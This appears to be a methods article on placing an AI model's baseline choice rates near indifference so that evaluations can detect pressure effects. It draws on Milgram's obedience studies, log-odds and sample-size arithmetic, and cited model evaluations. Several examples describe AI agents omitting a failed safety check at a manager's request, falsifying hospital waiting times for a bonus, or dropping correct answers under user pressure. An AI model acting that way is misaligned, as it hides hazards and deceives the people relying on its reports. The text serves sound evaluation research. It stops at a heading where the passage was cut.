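# Placing a model's baseline decisions near its indifference point, to avoid ceiling and floor effects

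## What a behavioural-shift test measures and why the baseline matters

A behavioural-shift test measures whether an AI model acts differently when the evaluator adds an incentive, an instruction or a claim of authority to its situation. The evaluator runs one scenario many times with the addition and many times without it, and compares how often the model takes a certain action. The test can miss a real influence if the model always or never takes the action without the addition, because the two sets of runs can then come out identical. One remedy is to choose or adjust scenarios so that, without the addition, the model takes the action in some runs and not in others.

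In a hypothetical test, an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to work through a task) has to file a safety report for a factory. Its folder holds twelve inspection results, one of which, for a pressure valve, is a fail. One version of the scenario has only these results, while the other adds a message from the plant manager asking the agent to leave the valve out. The evaluator runs each version 100 times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and the same scenario can end differently each time. The evaluator then counts the reports that omit the failed check.

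The cue is the incentive, instruction or claim of authority that the test adds to the scenario, in this case the manager's message. The baseline rate is the share of repeated runs without the cue in which the model takes the measured action, here leaving the valve out of its report. The shift is the change in that rate, in percentage points, when the cue is added. If the agent leaves the valve out of 10 of 100 reports without the message and 35 of 100 with it, the baseline rate is 10% and the shift is 25 points.

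A shift of that size is good evidence that the message changes how often the agent omits the check in this scenario. The message is the only difference between the two versions, so the only other explanation for the extra omissions is chance. The shift doesn't show why the message has this effect. The agent may defer to managers, or it may take the request as a hint that somebody has already replaced the valve.

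### When the rate does not move

Now suppose the agent includes the failed valve in all 100 reports without the message and all 100 with it. The baseline rate and the shift are both zero. The manager may have no influence over the agent, but two other situations would produce the same 200 reports.

The manager's message may have made the agent more inclined to omit the failed pressure valve, but not enough to change its report. An agent firmly set on reporting the valve can become somewhat less firm and still report it every time. With a less serious fault, the same message might have changed the decision in a good share of the runs. Or the message may have had the opposite effect, since a model could treat a request to conceal a failed check as a warning sign and become more determined to report it. An omission rate of 0% cannot fall any further, so that agent's record would look the same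 as the record of one that ignored the manager.

The same problem occurs at the other end of the scale. With a faded floor marking in place of the valve, the agent may leave the marking out of every report without being asked. The count then stays at 100 if the manager's message makes the agent more inclined to omit it, and may well stay there if the message makes the agent slightly suspicious.

A floor effect is the failure to register a change because the baseline rate is already near 0%, and a ceiling effect is the same failure near 100%. At a floor, the test cannot show a decrease and may miss an increase if the cue is weak; at a ceiling, the directions are reversed. A strong cue can still produce a large shift away from the extreme. If the agent never omits the valve unprompted but omits it in 80 of 100 runs after the manager has written, the result is about as clear as this kind of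 test can give. The problem arises when the test finds no shift, because an evaluator with an extreme baseline cannot safely infer that the cue had no influence, and calling a model resistant to pressure depends on that inference.

There may be a fault, less serious than the pressure valve but more serious than the faded marking, that the agent leaves out about half the time. A scenario with that fault is at the model's indifference point, where the model is equally likely to take either of two actions. The omission rate can then rise or fall by about 50 percentage points, and under the usual statistical model of a two-way choice, a cue of a given strength shifts the rate more at this point than anywhere else. The drawback is that the evaluator is now studying moderately serious faults, when the pressure valve may have been the case that mattered.

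An agent can have a 50% reporting rate over a mixed batch of scenarios without being near its indifference point in any of them. For example, an agent that always reports failed valves and always omits faded markings will average 50% over a batch with equal numbers of both.

### Milgram's ceiling

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran into this problem in 1961 while preparing his experiments on obedience. An experimenter told a volunteer to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a machine with 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram classed volunteers who went on to the last switch as obedient and those who stopped earlier as defiant.

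Milgram first planned to test whether people would give harsher shocks if others around them did, according to the reconstruction from his papers in *Looking back* (Russell, 2010). The group was the cue. To measure its effect, Milgram needed to know how far a person would go without it, so he planned to use a lone volunteer under an experimenter's orders as the baseline. His proposal assumed that the group would produce far more compliance. His students ran a first pilot in late 1960, and he was astonished by its completion rate, which *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) gives as 60%. The lone volunteer then became the main subject of the research.

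Other people's guesses about the baseline were no better. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict how many of 100 people would continue to the highest shock. Their average answer was 1.2, and nobody said more than 3.

In the first pilot the volunteers could dimly see the learner through a screen, and Milgram noticed that some of them looked away and carried on. He wondered whether more would finish if there were nothing to see. In July 1961 he put a solid wall between volunteer and learner and had the learner make no sound. "Virtually all subjects" went to the end of the board, according to his 1965 paper, *Some Conditions of Obedience and Disobedience to Authority*, as quoted by Russell. Later summaries often round this up to 100%, but Milgram's own wording is a little weaker. According to an article in Scientific American, too, "almost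 every teacher" reached 450 volts.

Milgram wrote in the 1965 paper that near-total compliance deprived him of "an adequate basis for scaling obedient tendencies". If everyone finishes, the experimenter cannot tell a person who barely went along from one who would have gone along with far worse, or find out which circumstances make people more obedient. Milgram concluded that he had to add something to strengthen the volunteers' resistance.

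That force was protest from the learner. In the first official condition it was modest. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then stopped answering. Of 40 volunteers, 26 (65%) went to the end. Milgram's table of stopping points suggests that the pounding made the others stop. No volunteer stopped before 300 volts, and nine of the 14 who defied the experimenter did so directly after one of the two bouts of pounding. The drop from nearly 100% is not a clean measure of a shift, because the pilot and the official condition used different volunteers, though only days separated them. When Milgram tried spoken protests, mild ones proved inadequate and he had to make them more vehement. At a ceiling, one would expect that result whether the mild protests had a weak influence or none.

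The rate could rise or fall from 65%, and in later conditions it did both. The figures below come from a textbook table, Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*. Milgram's baseline already included the experimenter's orders, so it is not quite a baseline rate in the sense defined above. The cues here are the further changes he made. He compared the two conditions that brought the learner closer with a version in which the learner protested aloud, where 62.5% of participants finished. For the other conditions, the comparison is a version in which the learner also complained about his heart, where 65% finished.

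| Change to the procedure | Rate before | Rate after | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer assists, and someone else gives the shock | 65% | 92.5% | +27.5 |
| An office building in Bridgeport replaces Yale | 65% | 47.5% | −17.5 |
| The learner sits in the same room | 62.5% | 40% | −22.5 |
| The volunteer must force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 62.5% | 30% | −32.5 |
| The experimenter is absent | 65% | 20.5% | −44.5 |
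| Two fellow participants, both actors, refuse to go on | 65% | 10% | −55 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 65% | 0% | −65 |

If Milgram had kept the silent learner as his baseline, the increase in the first row could not have appeared, because obedience would already have been at its ceiling. The largest falls would probably still have appeared, since obedience had plenty of room to fall. The smaller ones are more doubtful. Moving from Yale to a shabbier address might have made no visible difference to people with nothing holding them back. In the last row, obedience reached its floor. Nobody obeyed when the experimenters disagreed, so the fall of 65 points was the largest possible from his actual baseline of 65%, and a stronger deterrent would have produced the same number.

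The 65% baseline also made a null result informative. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) placed two actors beside the volunteer. When the actors defied the experimenter, most volunteers stopped too. When the actors followed every order, there was no clear increase in compliance. That would have been uninformative with a baseline near 100%, because compliance could hardly have risen. With a baseline of 65%, it is some evidence that obedient peers add little to the effect of an experimenter's orders, though groups of a few dozen people are too small to rule out a slight increase.

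Room to move is not enough, however, if the conditions being compared differ in more than one way. In the textbook table, women obeyed at 65%, the same rate as men. Russell reports archival work by Gina Perry which found that the experimenter gave up after the fourth of his scripted prompts in the early conditions. By the time he ran the women's condition, he was straying far from the script, and he told one woman to continue 26 times. If he pressed the women harder, the equal rates do not establish that women and men were equally obedient.

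Milgram's 65% also differs from a model's baseline rate of 65%. Each of his volunteers took part once, so the figure is a share of people, and every one of them could have been quite sure what to do. An evaluator who runs one scenario 100 times on one model measures how often that model makes a given choice. Milgram had moved a population into the middle of the scale, which does not put any particular person at an indifference point. Many of his volunteers do seem to have been torn, though. He describes people who sweated, trembled and dug their nails into their flesh, and who often still went on to the last switch.

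Milgram moved obedience away from the ceiling for the sake of measurement, but historians report that he had first pushed it up on purpose. By Russell's account, he wanted the first official experiment to "maximize obedience", because a low rate would have surprised nobody, and he kept adding pressures and easing the volunteers' discomfort until nearly all of them finished. Jarrett (2010), in *Milgram’s personal archive reveals how he created the ‘strongest obedience situation’*, lists some of the adjustments: Milgram replaced the label "LETHAL" on the last switches with "XXX", and he cut a pledge to obey that sounded too much like the Nazis. He put a little resistance back only after the silent pilot, and Russell thinks he probably expected a rate slightly above the 65% he got. Edward E. Jones, who reviewed the first paper for a journal, called the experiment at best a "triumph of social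 engineering".

Russell sees nothing underhanded in this sort of exploratory piloting, and the two motives are compatible. But the 65% rate came out of months of adjustment, so it is partly a product of that adjustment and a poor estimate of how readily people obey authority in general. This objection applies less to comparisons between conditions, because the conditions being compared share the same adjusted procedure, although the differences between them might well be larger or smaller in a situation that nobody had tuned.

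## How a given push shows up at different baselines

An evaluator sees how often a model takes an action and has to infer from that how far a cue moved its inclination. The same movement can change the rate by 23 percentage points or by a fraction of a point, depending on the baseline. Two simple rules of choice help explain why. The model may always take the action it prefers, or it may take each action with some probability.

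### A model that always takes its preferred action

Suppose the factory agent can either report a fault or leave it out, and always does whichever it prefers. Its lead is how strongly it prefers its baseline choice to the alternative, and the push is how far the cue moves that preference towards the alternative. Say the agent prefers reporting the failed valve by 4 units and the manager's message pushes it 1 unit towards omission. It still prefers reporting by 3 units, so the valve appears in every report. With a less serious fault, the lead might be only 0.5 units. The same message would then make the agent prefer omission by 0.5 units, and the omission rate would go from 0% to 100%.

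So the choice flips only if the push is at least as large as the lead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for models that drop a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. It adds that when there are more than two options, a push of that size does not guarantee a flip to the suggested answer, because the model may choose a third. An agent that can also write back to the manager with a question has such a third option.

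An evaluator learns more from a null result when the lead is small. If the rate stays at zero, the flip condition implies that the push was smaller than the lead. With a lead of 4, the push could still have been large, but a lead of 0.1 rules out all but very small pushes and gives the evaluator good grounds for saying that the message has little influence.

A flip also gives only a coarse measure of the push. With a lead of 0.5, a push of 0.6 and a push of 6 both produce a shift of 100 points. To measure the push, the evaluator needs several scenarios with different leads. If the message flips the decision in every scenario with a lead below 1.2 and in none with a lead above it, the push is about 1.2. The baseline rate doesn't help find those leads, because under this rule it is always 0% or 100%.

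### A model that chooses with some probability

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that is nearly indifferent between two options will choose one in some runs and the other in the rest. Economists model this kind of choice by adding noise to a rule under which the chooser always takes the most valuable option. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy derives choice probabilities from that rule by letting part of each option's value vary unpredictably from one choice to the next. With a convenient assumption about the noise, the probability of choosing an option follows an S-shaped logistic curve as its advantage over the alternative grows.

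The horizontal axis of that curve shows log-odds. The odds of an action are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it happens, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50%, the indifference point, has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A rate of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2, and 90% has +2.2. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, so they keep falling as the rate approaches zero, to −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%. An agent that omits a fault in 10% of runs favours reporting it by 2.2 log-odds.

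When a language model answers with a single letter, the logistic curve follows from how the model chooses its answer. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next word or letter. At the standard sampling setting, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of one answer against the other. Yao and colleagues read lead and push directly from these scores, and *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines a "belief push" in much the same way. For an agent that writes a whole safety report, the curve is only an approximation.

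A push adds to the log-odds, so a push of +1 multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, at any baseline. If the baseline omission rate is 10%, the odds of omission rise from 0.111 to 0.302, which corresponds to a rate of 0.302/1.302, or 23%. The same push can change the rate by a very different amount at other baselines.

| Baseline rate | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Rate with the cue | Shift (points) |
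|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.9 | −5.9 | 0.27% | +0.17 |
| 1% | −4.6 | −3.6 | 2.7% | +1.7 |
| 10% | −2.2 | −1.2 | 23% | +13 |
| 50% | 0 | +1.0 | 73% | +23 |
| 90% | +2.2 | +3.2 | 96% | +6 |
| 99% | +4.6 | +5.6 | 99.6% | +0.6 |

The shift in probability at a 50% baseline is about 135 times the shift at a 0.1% baseline, although the cue changes the model's preference by the same amount in both cases.

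In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 600,000 runs using a model in which each feature of a scenario adds its own amount to the log-odds of an unsanctioned action. They point out that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is far larger relative to its starting point. They treat 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% as roughly equal steps on the log-odds scale, because each is a push of about 0.7, which about doubles the odds.

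In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell 44.5 percentage points when the experimenter was absent and rose 27.5 points when someone else gave the shock. In log-odds, the two changes are nearly the same size, about 2.0 and 1.9, because the rise brought obedience close to 100%, where a given change in log-odds produces a smaller change in percentage points.

### How many runs the evaluator needs

A small shift is a problem because the evaluator has to tell it apart from chance. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. If the cue does nothing, the comparison wrongly reports an effect in 5% of experiments; if the cue has a push of the assumed size, the comparison detects it in 80% of them. The usual formula for the number of runs, which follows from the general one in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, is

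n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of runs in each condition, p₁ is the baseline rate and p₂ is the rate with the cue. The constants 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and stand for the 5% level and the 80% power. The square bracket holds the chance variation in the two sets of runs, and the denominator is the shift squared. For a push of +1 from 50%, p₂ is 0.731, the bracket comes to 0.447 and the squared shift to 0.0534, so n is 66.

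| Baseline rate | Runs per condition | Expected actions without the cue | Expected actions with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,904 | 10 | 27 |
| 1% | 1,008 | 10 | 27 |
| 10% | 121 | 12 | 28 |
| 50% | 66 | 33 | 48 |
| 90% | 272 | 245 | 261 |
| 99% | 2,690 | 2,663 | 2,680 |

Near the floor, the evaluator needs to observe about 10 omissions without the message and 27 with it, whether the baseline is 1% or 0.1%. Collecting that many omissions takes about ten times as many runs at 0.1% as at 1%.

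The counts are approximate. *Statistical primer* gives a variant that averages the two rates in one part of the calculation. At a 50% baseline, this variant gives 69 runs instead of the 66 from the formula above, a difference too small to matter for planning.

With 100 runs of each version, as in the factory test, an evaluator would detect a push of +1 from a 50% baseline about 93% of the time. With the same push from a baseline of 0.1%, there is a 69% chance that neither set of runs contains any omissions. Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this floor when the first versions of their scenarios typically produced no cases of the behaviour they wanted to study.

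Weaker cues require more runs at any baseline. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) planned for 796 observations per condition to detect a difference between 50% and 57%, a push of only 0.28. From a 5% baseline, the same push would raise the rate to 6.5%, and detecting it would take about 3,700 observations per condition.

### Why the middle wins although it is noisier

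Detection is easiest at a 50% baseline, even though that is also where results vary most by chance. At a 1% baseline, the number of omissions is nearly the same in every set of 100 runs, while at 50% it can easily be 43 in one set and 55 in the next.

For a small push d, the shift is about d × p(1 − p), because p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic curve at a rate of p. The typical chance error in the difference between two rates is about √(2p(1 − p)/n). Both are largest at 50%, but the error grows only with the square root of p(1 − p). Moving the baseline from 1% to 50% raises p(1 − p) from about 0.01 to 0.25. This makes the shift about 25 times larger and the error about 5 times larger, so the ratio of shift to error is about 5 times higher.

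Educational testing uses the same quantity, p(1 − p). In *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook on evaluating AI systems, Truong and Koyejo (2025) use it to measure how much information one answer gives about a model's ability. They assume a standard statistical model in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. The information is greatest when the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Truong and Koyejo write that a question a model gets right or wrong 99% of the time reveals almost nothing.

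Whether 50% is the best or worst baseline for detecting an effect depends on what is held fixed. Advice on sample sizes often treats it as the worst, which is correct if the shift is the same number of points at every baseline, because noise is greatest at 50%. For example, *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) calculates that resolving a five-point difference between two success rates takes about 1,600 runs per condition at 50%. The same formula gives about 300 around 5%. If the push is constant instead, 50% is the best baseline. The case for near-indifference scenarios therefore assumes that a cue applies a constant push rather than a constant shift in points.

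### The best baseline for a cue with a known direction

For a very small push, the best baseline is 50%. For a larger push in a direction that the evaluator can predict, the best baseline is a little off 50% in the opposite direction, so that the rates with and without the cue fall on either side of 50%. If the expected push is d in log-odds, the best baseline has log-odds of −d/2. For a push of +1, the best baseline is 38%, and the cue raises the rate to 62%.

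A baseline of 38% instead of 50% saves the evaluator only four runs per condition (62 instead of 66). A baseline of 27% also needs 66, because a shift from 27% to 50% is as easy to detect as one from 50% to 73%. Aiming low also makes the effect harder to detect if the evaluator has guessed its direction wrongly. If the manager's message instead makes the agent suspicious, with a push of −1, the evaluator would need 80 runs at a baseline of 38% but still 66 at 50%. Saving four runs hardly justifies that risk unless the direction is nearly certain, so 50% is the natural target for a cue that might work either way.

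The correction is larger for a strong cue. For an expected push of +2, the best baseline is 27%. Starting at 50% hides some of the effect because the curve flattens near the top.

### A usable range

Few scenarios will have a baseline exactly at the target, and they don't need to. For a push of +1, the evaluator needs 76 runs per condition at a 20% baseline, 90 at 15%, 121 at 10% and 219 at 5%. The number of runs rises gradually and then steeply as the baseline falls, so there is no sharp cutoff where a scenario stops being useful.

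A range of roughly 15% to 85% is a reasonable working choice. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a study of whether models act against their own moral judgment, used those limits to select scenarios with mixed outcomes. The limits are a convention, not a result of the derivation, and a laboratory with cheap runs or a strong cue can use a wider range. Scenarios near the limits can also be misclassified, because the evaluator only has an estimate of each baseline. With the 32 runs per scenario in that study, a scenario with a true rate of 10% would have an estimated rate inside the range about one time in five.

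A symmetric range of baselines is suitable when the evaluator doesn't know which way the cue will push. If the cue can only push upwards, a baseline of 85% needs 183 runs, twice as many as a baseline of 15%. An evaluator who was sure of an upward push of +1 and wanted to use at most 90 runs per scenario would accept baselines from 15% to about 68%.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared sixty models, so it used a different rule for choosing scenes. It kept a scene if a panel of eleven models split on it, because a scene on which every model holds firm can't show a difference between models. A split panel doesn't mean that any single model is near indifference, just as a split among Milgram's volunteers didn't mean that any one of them was.

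### What the derivation assumes

The formula for the number of runs relies on the runs being independent. They are if the evaluator samples each one afresh, but software can make them dependent. After releasing a first version of the study, Reblitz-Richardson discovered that some runs of different scenarios had shared the same stream of random numbers. Accounting for this widened the affected error margins by 10 to 48%.

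The exact figures also depend on using a logistic curve. Another common S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, would change the run counts somewhat, but the best baseline for a small push would still be 50%.

The assumption that the push is the same size at every baseline matters much more, and it can fail in obvious ways. For example, a manager who asks an agent to leave out a faded floor marking is making an ordinary request, but the same words about a failed pressure valve may sound like a cover-up. Changing the fault would then change the push as well as the lead.

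If the push does vary, the advantage of the middle can shrink or vanish. A push of about 1.3 from a 10% baseline is as easy to detect as a push of +1 from 50%. From a 1% baseline, the push would need to be about 2.7. So modest variation could erase the advantage of 50% over 10%, but the advantage of 50% over 1% would survive a good deal of variation. In measurements by Yao and colleagues, the push from a user's suggestion placed before a multiple-choice question varied by no more than a factor of two or three between a model's least and most firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold. That is constant enough for the general argument, but not for fine distinctions between baselines.

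In the same study, the assumption failed when the suggestion came as a reply to an answer the model had already given. Several models then abandoned their firmest answers about as readily as their least firm ones. Such a cue works more like an override than a push. Suppose the manager's message makes the agent obey without further thought in 5% of runs, whatever the fault, and has no effect in the others. From a baseline of zero, the omission rate rises to 5%, which takes about 150 runs per condition to detect. From a baseline of 50%, the rate rises only to 52.5%, because half of the obedient runs would have ended in omission anyway, and detecting that change takes about 6,300 runs per condition. An evaluator who cannot rule out an override should therefore keep some scenarios at the floor as well as in the middle.

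## Finding out where a model's baseline lies

An evaluator who wants scenarios near a model's indifference point has to measure the baseline rate, because a scenario that looks finely balanced to its writer may be easy for the model. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether hardship stories sway models that apply written rules, such as a lender's. Most of their cases had a clear correct answer, so they added three borderline ones and ran each about 320 times across eight models. In one, a loan applicant had a credit score of 680 when the minimum was 680, debts at 39.8% of income when the limit was 40%, and a stated income that differed from the documents by 4.94% when the limit was 5%. The models approved this loan in 100% of runs, and Chun and Elkins point out that the applicant did technically meet the thresholds.

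The other two cases had approval rates of 76.7% and 74.3%. Each contained a term that the rules left to judgment, such as "substantial progress", which might or might not describe a student who had finished 40% of an assignment. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a vague criterion is a better source of uncertainty than a number close to a clear limit. Neither rate is any one model's baseline, because both pool eight models and include the runs with a hardship story.

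### Running the scenario without the cue

The evaluator first fixes the model's full input, including the wording and any list of options, and its answer format. The evaluator also fixes the model version, whether the model reasons before it answers, and the software that connects the evaluator to the model. Changing any of these can move the baseline.

The evaluator then prepares a matched twin, a copy of the scenario in which only the cue is removed or replaced with neutral text. Removing the cue is simplest, but it also shortens the text, so many researchers replace it instead. In the factory test, the twin could replace the cue with a message from the manager about parking.

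It is easy to mistake a model's rate under pressure for its baseline rate. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct plays a hospital administrator whose job depends on a bonus for short waiting times. The model falsified the waiting time in 20 of 32 runs. This rate is near the middle of the scale, but it isn't a baseline because the text already included the bonus and the threat to the job. When mundane sentences replaced them, falsifying was no longer the majority choice.

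Next, the evaluator runs the twin many times, starting a fresh conversation each time so that no answer influences another. If the model picks from a list, the evaluator rotates the order of the options. Reblitz-Richardson used a new random order for every run. The factory agent has no list of options, but the evaluator can still shuffle the twelve inspection results in its folder. The evaluator then repeats the runs with several paraphrases that keep the facts the same, and counts the answers separately for each order and each wording.

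### Boundary proximity

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, summarise how near a scenario is to a model's indifference point with a number they call boundary proximity:

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of runs in which the model gives one of two answers. If the factory agent omits a fault in 50 of 100 reports, p is 0.5 and u is 1, the highest possible value. If it omits the fault in 10 of 100, u is 1 − |0.2 − 1|, or 0.2. If it never omits the fault, u is 0. The formula ignores which side the model is on, so a rate of 90% also has a u of 0.2. In effect, u is twice the share of the rarer answer, and a range of baselines from 15% to 85% is the same as a u of at least 0.3.

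Huang and Zhang asked each model for a moral verdict on 240 short stories, 21 times per story. Depending on the model, 175 to 223 stories had a u of 0. When a user then expressed the opposite opinion with fair confidence, the shift was about 40 points larger on stories with a u of at least 0.35 than on those with a u of 0. The logistic curve predicts a difference in that direction, but the two groups may also differ in other ways.

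### How little a small pilot proves

A model with a u of 0 in a pilot may still sometimes give the other answer. If it gives the rarer answer with probability q, the chance that 21 runs all give the common one is (1 − q)²¹, which is 5% when q is 13%. So 21 identical answers are compatible with a minority rate of up to 13% at 95% confidence, as Huang and Zhang note. The same calculation gives the following limits for other pilots.

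| Runs, all with the same answer | Highest minority rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A push of +1 takes about eight times as many runs to detect from a 1% baseline as from a 10% baseline. An evaluator who has only a pilot of 21 identical answers can't tell which baseline applies, and so doesn't know how many runs to plan.

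Small pilots also make extreme scenarios look usable. In a pilot of 32 runs, a scenario needs only 5 positive runs to fall inside the 15% to 85% range, so about one in five scenarios with a true rate of 10% will pass. Their measured rates will tend to fall back towards 10% in later runs, so the test should measure the baseline again instead of reusing the pilot's result.

Even when a scenario's true rate is 50%, the measured rate varies. About 95% of the time, between 11 and 21 of 32 runs will be positive, giving an estimate between 34% and 66%. Narrowing the margin to 10 points either way takes about 100 runs. To reduce the total number of runs, it is sensible to run each scenario 20 or 30 times first, discard the clearly one-sided ones, and run the rest about 100 times.

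### Four ways to get 50%

More runs reduce chance error, but they don't show why a rate is near 50%. The options may be closely balanced for the model, or the model may tend to pick a certain letter or position in the list, or its answer may depend on the wording. The 50% may also be an average over some scenarios in which the model always takes the action and others in which it never does. Counting answers separately by scenario, wording, letter and position distinguishes these cases.

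| Source of the 50% | What the separate counts show |
|---|---|
| A close decision | About 50% in each order of the options and in each wording |
| A preference for a letter or position | Near 0% in one order and near 100% in the other |
| Sensitivity to wording | Rates that differ widely between paraphrases |
| An average over scenarios | Individual scenarios near 0% or 100% |

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each and swapped the labels A and B in half of the 40 runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs. Each action was labelled B in half of them, so the model's average rate for either action was exactly 50%.

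Rotating the options is the standard cure for this bias. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls it the only workable one for models that evaluators reach through a hosted service that returns text. But if the evaluator looks only at the average, rotation turns a strong letter preference into apparent balance. The test is to compare the two orders. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, does this with two quantities:

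z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

Here p₊ is the rate of an action when it has a given label or position, and p₋ is its rate when the other action has that label or position. The effect of the label or position cancels out of z, and the preference between the actions cancels out of b. For a close decision, z and b are both near 0. For Opus on the dilemma above, z is also 0, but b is 1 or −1, depending on which letter the evaluator takes as the reference.

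A cruder test checks whether the most common letter is the same in both orders. Won and colleagues found this on all 18 dilemmas for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and on 11 for Opus. These counts need a comparison with chance because, with 20 runs per order, a model that picked either letter with equal probability would meet the criterion on 34% of dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 5, with 9 of 18, was not clearly above chance.

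The problem depended heavily on how the researchers accessed the model. DeepSeek's average rates were about 3 points from 50% through a client that left little room for reasoning, and about 32 points away when it could reason first. The share of dilemmas in which it chose the same letter in both orders of the options fell from 100% to 22%. Won and colleagues claim only that the earlier figures measured the model's preference for a letter, not that its answers with reasoning show its true values.

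The letter preference may be a sign of indifference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that a model with no strong opinion may express this by always choosing A, and reports that treating such answers as a 50–50 preference explained the model's other choices much better. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options, and found that order mattered most at intermediate time horizons for most model families. Both results make sense if the letter determines the choice when the options are otherwise nearly equal.

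A model can be indifferent between two actions and still be near a ceiling or a floor on every run, which makes the scenario a poor place to measure a cue. Suppose the model has no preference between the actions but prefers the letter B by 4 log-odds. It chooses a given action 98% of the time when that action is labeled B and 2% of the time when it is labeled A, which averages to 50%. A cue that adds 1 log-odds toward that action raises these rates to 99.3% and 4.7%, so the average rises by only 2 points. The same cue would add 23 points if the model chose the action 50% of the time under both labels.

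Huang found that GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, favoured the affirmative verdict on yes-or-no questions, whatever the question and whatever words or letters were used for the verdict. Reversing the question or the answer order cannot reveal this bias. A better remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of those classifications. The factory agent already works this way, since it writes a report.

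**Wording.** *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave eight models five versions of each dilemma, at a setting that removes nearly all randomness. The models gave the same answer 91.7% to 98.6% of the time when an identical prompt was repeated, but a model's choice stayed the same across the five versions in only 57.4% to 69.2% of dilemmas. Pooling such versions could easily produce a rate of 50% from a model that answered each one consistently.

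An evaluator can test whether paraphrases share a baseline by calculating a rate for each one. With 20 runs per paraphrase and a true rate of 50%, chance alone will spread the rates from about 30% to 70%, but it will hardly ever produce 5% for one and 95% for another. If the rates differ that much, the evaluator can treat each paraphrase as a scenario with its own baseline.

Agreement between paraphrases is harder to interpret at an extreme baseline, where a model may look insensitive to wording only because it is far from its indifference point. Huang addresses this by fitting a curve with one parameter for the effect of the wording and another for how sharply the model's answers change near the indifference point. The estimates depend mostly on the dilemmas closest to that point.

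A pooled rate near 50% can come from averaging one-sided scenarios, so the evaluator calculates u for each scenario before averaging. If half the scenarios have a rate of 0% and half have a rate of 100%, the pooled rate of 50% gives a u of 1, but the average of the individual u values is 0.

An average over models can also hide large shifts in individual models. In Chun and Elkins' case of the unfinished assignment, the hardship story raised approvals by an average of 8.2 points across eight models, which could have been due to chance. But the shift was 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 36.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast. These two shifts were among the largest of many comparisons, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

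If the rate stays near 50% in each order and wording of a single scenario, a close decision is the most likely explanation. The evaluator can check this by making the scenario slightly more or less serious, which should move the rate if the decision is close.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Some models' outputs include the probability of each possible next word. If the answer is a single letter, the evaluator can use these probabilities to calculate the baseline without repeated runs. If the two letters have log-probabilities a and b, the model chooses the first at a rate of eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). This formula ignores every other word the model could produce, so the evaluator should check that the two letters account for most of the total probability. Reblitz-Richardson required at least 50%.

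One such reading can distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 3%, which 100 runs often cannot do. It is less useful for a model that reasons before answering. The probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning the model has written, so the evaluator would still have to sample many complete responses.

The reading can also be accurate but of little use. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested whether a regularity from opinion polls holds for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. When pollsters ask two yes-or-no questions, the share of people who say yes to one and no to the other is about the same whichever question comes first. In a 1997 Gallup poll on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest, it was about 22% in both orders.

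The measurements passed all of Kang's technical checks. Each answer label was a single token, almost no probability went to other words, and sampled answers matched the probabilities in spot checks. However, 17 of the 18 pairs of questions were saturated, which Kang defined as more than half of a pair's readings putting over 99% of the probability on one answer. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent hardly helped, since 7 of the 8 pairs in that version were also saturated.

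Many of these questions came from real surveys, including ones that divided the public. In the Gallup poll, half of the people called Clinton honest when pollsters asked about him first. A question can split a population, as Milgram's experiment did, without leaving a model undecided.

Saturation made the results hard to interpret. For one pair, the difference between the two question orders was −0.56 with one assignment of the letters A and B and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 described neither. In 4 of the 13 pairs with lettered answers, swapping the letters changed whether the regularity held. Kang recommends choosing a saturation check in advance and applying it before drawing conclusions. The study covers one model and one answer format, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The model may also have had strong preferences on some of the questions.

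### What temperature changes

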